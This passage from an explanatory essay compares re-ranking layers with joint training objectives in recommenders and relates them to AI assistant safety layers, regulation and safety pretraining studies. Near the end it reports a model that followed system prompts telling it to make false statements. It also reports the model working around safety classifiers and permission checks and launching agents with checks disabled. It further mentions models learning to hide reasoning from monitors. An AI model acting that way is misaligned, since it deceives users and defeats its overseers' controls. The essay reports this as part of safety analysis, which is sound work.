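This account relies heavily on leaked documents and a prominent critic, and Osborne denied that Facebook encourages bad content. The account also doesn't show that a joint objective would have done better. To get one, the integrity team would have had to persuade the feed's engineers to put a competing goal in their own models, which is probably harder than getting approval for a demotion. A company could reduce the imbalance by making the engagement team explain how its changes affect harmful content too. The numerical guardrails that Stray and colleagues describe can do this, whether the goal is in a layer or in the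 model.

### What an inspector can verify

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a music service promotes artist B's songs, and a re-ranker reserves the third slot in the five-song example for B. The inspector can reproduce the list from the scores and the rule, see that B's better song replaced A's third song, and calculate the loss in score.

Now suppose a jointly trained model gives A's songs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, and B's song 0.7. The user sees the same list, but the inspector can't tell whether B's song is third because of the fairness term or because the listener likes B.

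| Question | Separate layer | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|
| Do the final lists meet the target? | Check the logged lists | Check the logged lists |
| Which items moved because of the goal? | Compare the lists before and after the layer | Train a second model without the goal and compare |
| Is the goal still in force? | Check whether the layer still changes lists | Check the objective used to train the current model |
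| Are the model's scores accurate? | Compare them with users' responses | Compare them with users' responses |
| Did earlier stages drop suitable items? | Examine retrieval | Examine retrieval |

The advantage of a separate layer is that an inspector can find out what it did to a given list, but it doesn't make the rest of the recommender easier to check. If the layer demotes posts based on a classifier, the inspector also has to find out how often the classifier flags the wrong ones.

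The advantage is also smaller when the layer is a trained model. An inspector can see how Li and Hong's adapter changed a list, but can't tell from its parameters why it raised one song more than another. A fixed quota is much easier to explain. LinkedIn made a similar point about its recruiter search, where a recruiter could learn the share of women in a talent pool and then see the same share in the top results.

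An inspection that involves demographic data also needs privacy safeguards. LinkedIn built a system that lets a model's owners measure its fairness without seeing members' demographic data. The system works with both re-ranking and joint training, because it needs only the model's results and each member's group.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to explain and assess their recommenders, but it doesn't specify whether to add a new goal through re-ranking or training. Under Article 27, online platforms other than small businesses must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

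A company can explain a layer in one sentence, such as "we rank a post lower if fact-checkers have rated it false". It can also say that it trains a model for two goals, but users would learn little from seeing the weight λ, because its meaning depends on the units of the two losses.

The DSA imposes further duties on services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks, so a company can't assess only the layer it added.

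Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. It lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one possible measure, which could mean adding a demotion or changing the training objective.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor must assess whether the company complied with its duties and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Large platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024.

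These audits test compliance, and the DSA doesn't require an auditor to compare a layer with a joint objective or to calculate how much either one reduced a risk. A positive opinion is therefore weak evidence that a particular design works. Under Article 40, regulators can also require a very large service to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. For a joint objective, the most useful explanation would include a comparison with a model trained without the added goal.

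The DSA doesn't cover recommendations to users in the United States. Yan and colleagues note that companies without a legal duty to measure fairness may avoid measuring it, because evidence of unfairness could increase their liability.

### The case against separate layers

Sculley and colleagues' account of entanglement supports separate layers, but they also warn that such layers can form a "correction cascade", in which engineers train one model to correct another and perhaps a third to correct the second. Each correction makes the models beneath it harder to improve.

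Suppose listeners would play a newcomer's song half the time, but the base model gives it a score of 0.4. A correction adds 0.1, which makes the final score right. The base model's team then fixes the error, so the model gives 0.5 and the correction raises it to 0.6. Improving the model has made the final score wrong, so a team that tests it with the old correction in place may decide not to launch it. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to make the correction, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

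This problem mainly affects learned corrections and fixed bonuses. A floor would simply change fewer lists once the base model improved.

Layers can also accumulate. A service with ten layers that engineers can switch on or off has 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Sculley and colleagues make a similar point about old experimental code that companies leave in their systems. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because such code behaved unexpectedly.

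A separate layer is easy to remove as well as to add. An executive who wants more engagement this quarter can switch off a demotion without waiting for a new model. Removing a goal from a joint objective takes longer, because engineers have to retrain the model and check what else has changed. But the delay offers little protection if the company retrains every night. An engineer can set the goal's weight, λ, to zero, and the goal will begin to disappear with the next model. Outsiders may find that harder to detect than the removal of a published rule. With either method, the goal would be safer if removing it required approval from someone who isn't responsible for engagement.

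A visible layer can also draw attention away from an objective that hasn't changed. In December 2019, Facebook employees wrote that they had "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why harmful speech flourished on the platform. A company in that position could publish a long list of demotions while its models kept learning to promote the same kinds of posts.

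The company could check for this by regularly ranking a sample of posts with and without the layer and publishing both results. If harmful posts rise in the ranking without the layer while the final feed stays the same, the company is increasingly relying on the layer to offset what the model has learned.

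## The parallel with safety layers on AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also have to decide whether to train a goal into the model or enforce it from outside. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text, mostly from the internet, so it learns to produce harmful text too. They can deal with this by changing the pretraining data, training the model further, or adding a safety layer, which is a filter, classifier or rule around the trained model.

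### Matching the parts

| Method for recommenders | Nearest method for assistants | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | Output classifiers, best-of-n selection | Which replies reach the user |
| Joint training | Preference training | The model's parameters |
| Pre-processing | Filtering, rewriting or labelling pretraining data | What the model learns from |

An output classifier is a separate model that estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate is too high. In best-of-n selection, the assistant drafts n replies, which correspond to a recommender's candidate set, and another model scores them. The user sees only the highest-scoring reply, as if the recommendation page had one slot.

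Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher. The objective also penalises the assistant for moving away from the pretrained model, so it combines an old goal with a new one, like the joint objectives for recommenders.

Preference training begins only after pretraining has finished, so it is a kind of retrofit. It resembles the adapter that Li and Hong attach to a finished recommender, except that it changes the original parameters instead of adding to the output. Whether it counts as "inside the model" depends on whether "the base model" means the pretrained model or the one the company releases.

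Including the safety goal in pretraining is a closer counterpart to joint training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an objective that rewards the model for predicting acceptable sentences and penalises it for predicting unacceptable ones. The penalty's weight, α, has the same role as λ. This objective greatly reduced offensive text but only slightly reduced leaks of personal data.

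Some methods combine training with re-ranking. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) insert a warning tag at random points in harmful pretraining text, so that the model learns to associate the tag with harm. When the model later writes a reply, their search method extends several partial replies at once and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It drops the half with the highest tag probabilities and continues with the most likely of the remaining replies. The search is a form of re-ranking, but it relies on a signal the model learned from labelled data.

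### Users, operators and third parties

An assistant has at least three kinds of stakeholder besides its developer. The user makes the request. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt. Third parties are everyone else a reply could affect.

The interests of operators, users and third parties can conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to make false statements, in cases where it rated the harm as low. This favours the operator over the user. The safeguards against biological weapons and attacks on public infrastructure protect third parties, but their classifiers also block some harmless requests from users.

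Preference training also raises the question of whose preferences the reward represents. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that most studies recruited raters from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two prominent studies, raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, a disagreement that a single reward hides.

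### Reweighting the base model's replies

Preference training with a penalty for leaving the base model maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ base model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how much reward it takes to justify a move away from the base model. Without the penalty, the best possible model would give only the replies with the highest reward, and its answers would lose all their variety. With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple form:

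new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the base model has three possible replies. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 45% |
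| Adequate | 0.29 | 1 | 0.788 | 50% |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 2 | 0.074 | 5% |

The third column adds up to 1.562, which is Z. The excellent reply has the highest reward but remains rare, because the base model almost never gives it.

The new mix has an average reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.15, so its objective is 0.45. The unchanged base model has an objective of 0.31. A model that always gave the excellent reply would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 4.61, so its objective would be −2.61.

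A short proof shows that no other mix can do better. If p* is the mix that the formula gives, the objective can be rewritten as

β · log Z − β · KL(new model ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every new model, and the divergence in the second is zero only when the new model equals p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof in work on simulating RL for "black-box" agents.

A layer can produce the same mix without changing any parameters. In the example, it could keep each draft with probability exp(reward − 2), which is 14% for careless drafts, 37% for adequate ones and 100% for excellent ones, and ask for a new draft whenever it rejects one. The replies that reach the user are then 45% careless, 50% adequate and 5% excellent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and this kind of filtering as two ways to approximate the same target.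 Best-of-n selection gives a similar but not identical mix. With two drafts, it is 49% careless, 49% adequate and 2% excellent.

As with the equivalence results for fair classifiers, methods that give equal results don't necessarily need equal resources. The layer needs an average of 4.7 drafts per reply. With β = 0.25, the target is 2% careless, 34% adequate and 64% excellent replies, and the layer needs 64 drafts per reply. Training takes more computation at the start, but afterwards the model writes only one draft per reply.

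Neither method can introduce a reply that the base model never gives, since zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Similarly, a re-ranker cannot recommend a song that is missing from the candidate set. The limit applies to preference training as well as the layer, because giving such a reply any probability would make the penalty infinite. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but in the example, a reward of 2 would raise a one-in-a-million reply to only about five in a million. To make it common, developers would have to change the base model, relax the penalty or use a much larger reward.

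The formula describes the best result training could reach, and actual training only approximates it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty allows only a modest change, and that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. In one finding it cites, the penalty increased the reward model's score for a given distance from the base model but did not improve the replies by the true measure. Any error in the reward model affects both the layer and the trained model, just as a badly chosen exposure target affects both a re-ranker and a joint objective.

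### How deep later training goes

The formula covers replies from an unchanged model. It doesn't predict the effects of retraining the model for another purpose, and most evidence on those effects comes from small models.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues provided early evidence that timing or quantity matters. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their best method, a classifier labels every sentence as acceptable or not, the model learns from both kinds, and developers then ask it for acceptable text. Text from the model trained this way had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

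The researchers also tried introducing the labels late. Models with labels throughout training produced 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters. The figure was 1.8 when the labels covered only the second half of training and 2.3 when they covered only the last tenth. But the models that got labels earlier also got more of them, so the test can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of labels. The researchers graded the output with the same tools that had labelled the training data. They also tried RL with a KL penalty, but left it out because the results were not competitive with their other fine-tuning methods.

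Maini and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can return to its pretrained behaviour. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, some on ordinary web text and some on text they had changed for safety. They gave all the models the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

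| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After safety training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Safety training made the two models look alike, but a little unrelated maths training brought back most of the difference, leaving each model close to where it was after pretraining. The first row uses a different style of prompt, so it isn't strictly comparable with the last. The middle row is uncertain because the paper describes the rates as near zero but also says the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled after the maths training, which would put it at about 10% beforehand.

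The researchers also added their changes to the pretraining data one at a time and measured compliance after the maths training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above plus explanations of why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

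Adding warning tags lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8%. When the researchers used tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They present the 8% and 30% results as a comparison of early and late tagging, but the model with early tags was apparently also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and explanations. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% is therefore a better guide to what the tags added.

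The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness because the models refuse too much, but the models showed no such loss in its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model worse, but it has worked well elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were pretrained on filtered data and then tested for knowledge relevant to biological threats. The models remained resistant to acquiring that knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The same review cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it.

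The two results probably differ because the goals differ. Filtering suits the goal of keeping specialist knowledge out of replies, because a model can't easily supply what it never learned. Refusing a harmful request requires recognising it, and a model that has seen only the safest text gets little practice at that. In the formula, filtering lowers the base probability of the dangerous reply but doesn't raise that of a good refusal.

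Filtering for one subject may remove only a small part of the data. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist to remove 8.42% of pretraining documents, even though the researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

Other studies look for the best way and time to add safety data during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, with ordinary generation, models benefited when the data was added from the start or 20% of the way through. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds short reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models classified safe and unsafe content better than models given only later safety training. In a test on medical safety, the reflections also stopped a model from acting on unsafe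 behaviour it had generalised from safe data, which filtering and rewriting could not do.

These studies support early intervention, but their models are far smaller than the leading assistants. Maini and colleagues' safety training was also light, teaching the models to imitate good replies, with refusals making up about 10% of the data. A company that gives a much larger model more safety training may get a more durable result, and it can include safety data whenever it fine-tunes the model again.

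Changing the objective is also more expensive for an assistant than for a recommender that retrains every night. A developer who wants to change the assistant's pretraining data has to repeat the most expensive part of training or wait for the next model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies now use all three approaches together. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public, and classifiers block some of its work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards on the previous pair, from June 2026, as an overlay that acts when the model runs and is separate from its parameters.

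A separate layer suits this goal because the right reply depends on who is asking. A vaccine researcher and a stranger might send the same question, and the model can't check who sent it. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did. A layer outside the model can use the account's verified status instead of relying on such claims.

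A safety layer can also block harmless requests. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers block some because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for them. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Anthropic filtered the pretraining data for the model underneath the layer, then trained the model to follow a published set of values, which it calls a constitution. Even so, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The system prompt on Anthropic's own website, which is another kind of layer, includes safety instructions that improved the model's handling of such requests.

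Other developers besides Anthropic use this combination. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data and then training two versions of the model, one for capability and one for safety. A final model learns from both, so engineers have to combine the two goals in training rather than leave one to a filter.

OpenAI has moved towards judging the combination as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, so the statement isn't evidence that any of its models has met it.

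According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage and combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training teaches the model to act as its developers intend. Containment limits what the model can reach, and monitoring looks for harmful actions and can pause a run.

Training can damage a safety layer. In one of its guidelines, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the graders rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to hide the signs that a monitor relies on, without behaving any better. Similarly, a recommender trained to score well on the classifier that triggers demotions might learn to promote the harmful posts that the classifier misses.

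OpenAI's later statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on different protections at different stages. During training, when it is least sure of the model's behaviour, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets wider access.

Layers also use computation whenever they run. OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors. Re-ranking a few hundred songs with a precomputed bonus takes almost no computation by comparison.

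### Where the comparison fails

Some users of AI assistants look for gaps in the safeguards, and they need only one success, whereas most listeners don't try to defeat a re-ranker that promotes newcomers. A quota that failed on one list in 1,000 would hardly matter to a music service. But if a classifier misses one harmful reply in 1,000, and the misses are independent, a user who gets the model to produce 1,000 harmful replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

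An average failure rate is often enough to judge a recommender, but it is therefore less informative for an assistant. Korbak, Shi and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that produced bad output. Scores kept getting worse over ten rounds for every method that used feedback in pretraining, with no clear plateau. Early labels still helped. On personal data, the model with labels throughout pretraining took ten rounds to score as badly as a model with late labels did after one.

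An assistant that can use software tools may interfere with its own safeguards. A song can't influence the re-ranker in a recommender, although uploaders may disguise a video to avoid demotion. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with those checks switched off. Together these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

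**Open-ended outputs.** A re-ranker with 200 songs can choose one that the base model ranked 150th, but an assistant that drafts five replies can choose only from those five. In the medicine example, the chance that at least one of the five is excellent is 4.9%.

The safety layer also has less information to work with. A music service has a record of who made each song, but whether a reply is harmful is a judgement, and it may depend on earlier replies or on what the user does next. Exposure has no close equivalent, because demoting one artist gives the place to another, while blocking a reply doesn't give a place to anybody. Quotas and the Gini index therefore have no obvious use here.

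Timing is a further difficulty with assistants that act on a user's behalf. A re-ranker finishes before the page appears, but OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Developers therefore also restrict what the agent can reach. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, but it also says the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face showed why containment alone isn't enough for highly capable models.

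Retraining a recommender on user feedback can weaken a re-ranking boost. An assistant's parameters normally stay fixed between releases, and blocked replies don't automatically become training data, so an output classifier can keep working without the base model learning to counteract it.

Developers can still create a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, and Anthropic's training data include text generated by other models. Developers choose which of this text to use and how to reward it, so they have more control over the loop than a music service has over its listeners' clicks.

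The nearest equivalent to erosion is fine-tuning without safety data, as in Maini and colleagues' maths test. This is like retraining a recommender with the fairness weight λ set to zero. An output classifier would still work after the fine-tuning, but it would have more harmful replies to block. If it blocked 95% of them from either model, 1.9% of harmful requests would still succeed with the ordinary model and 0.4% with the safety-pretrained one.
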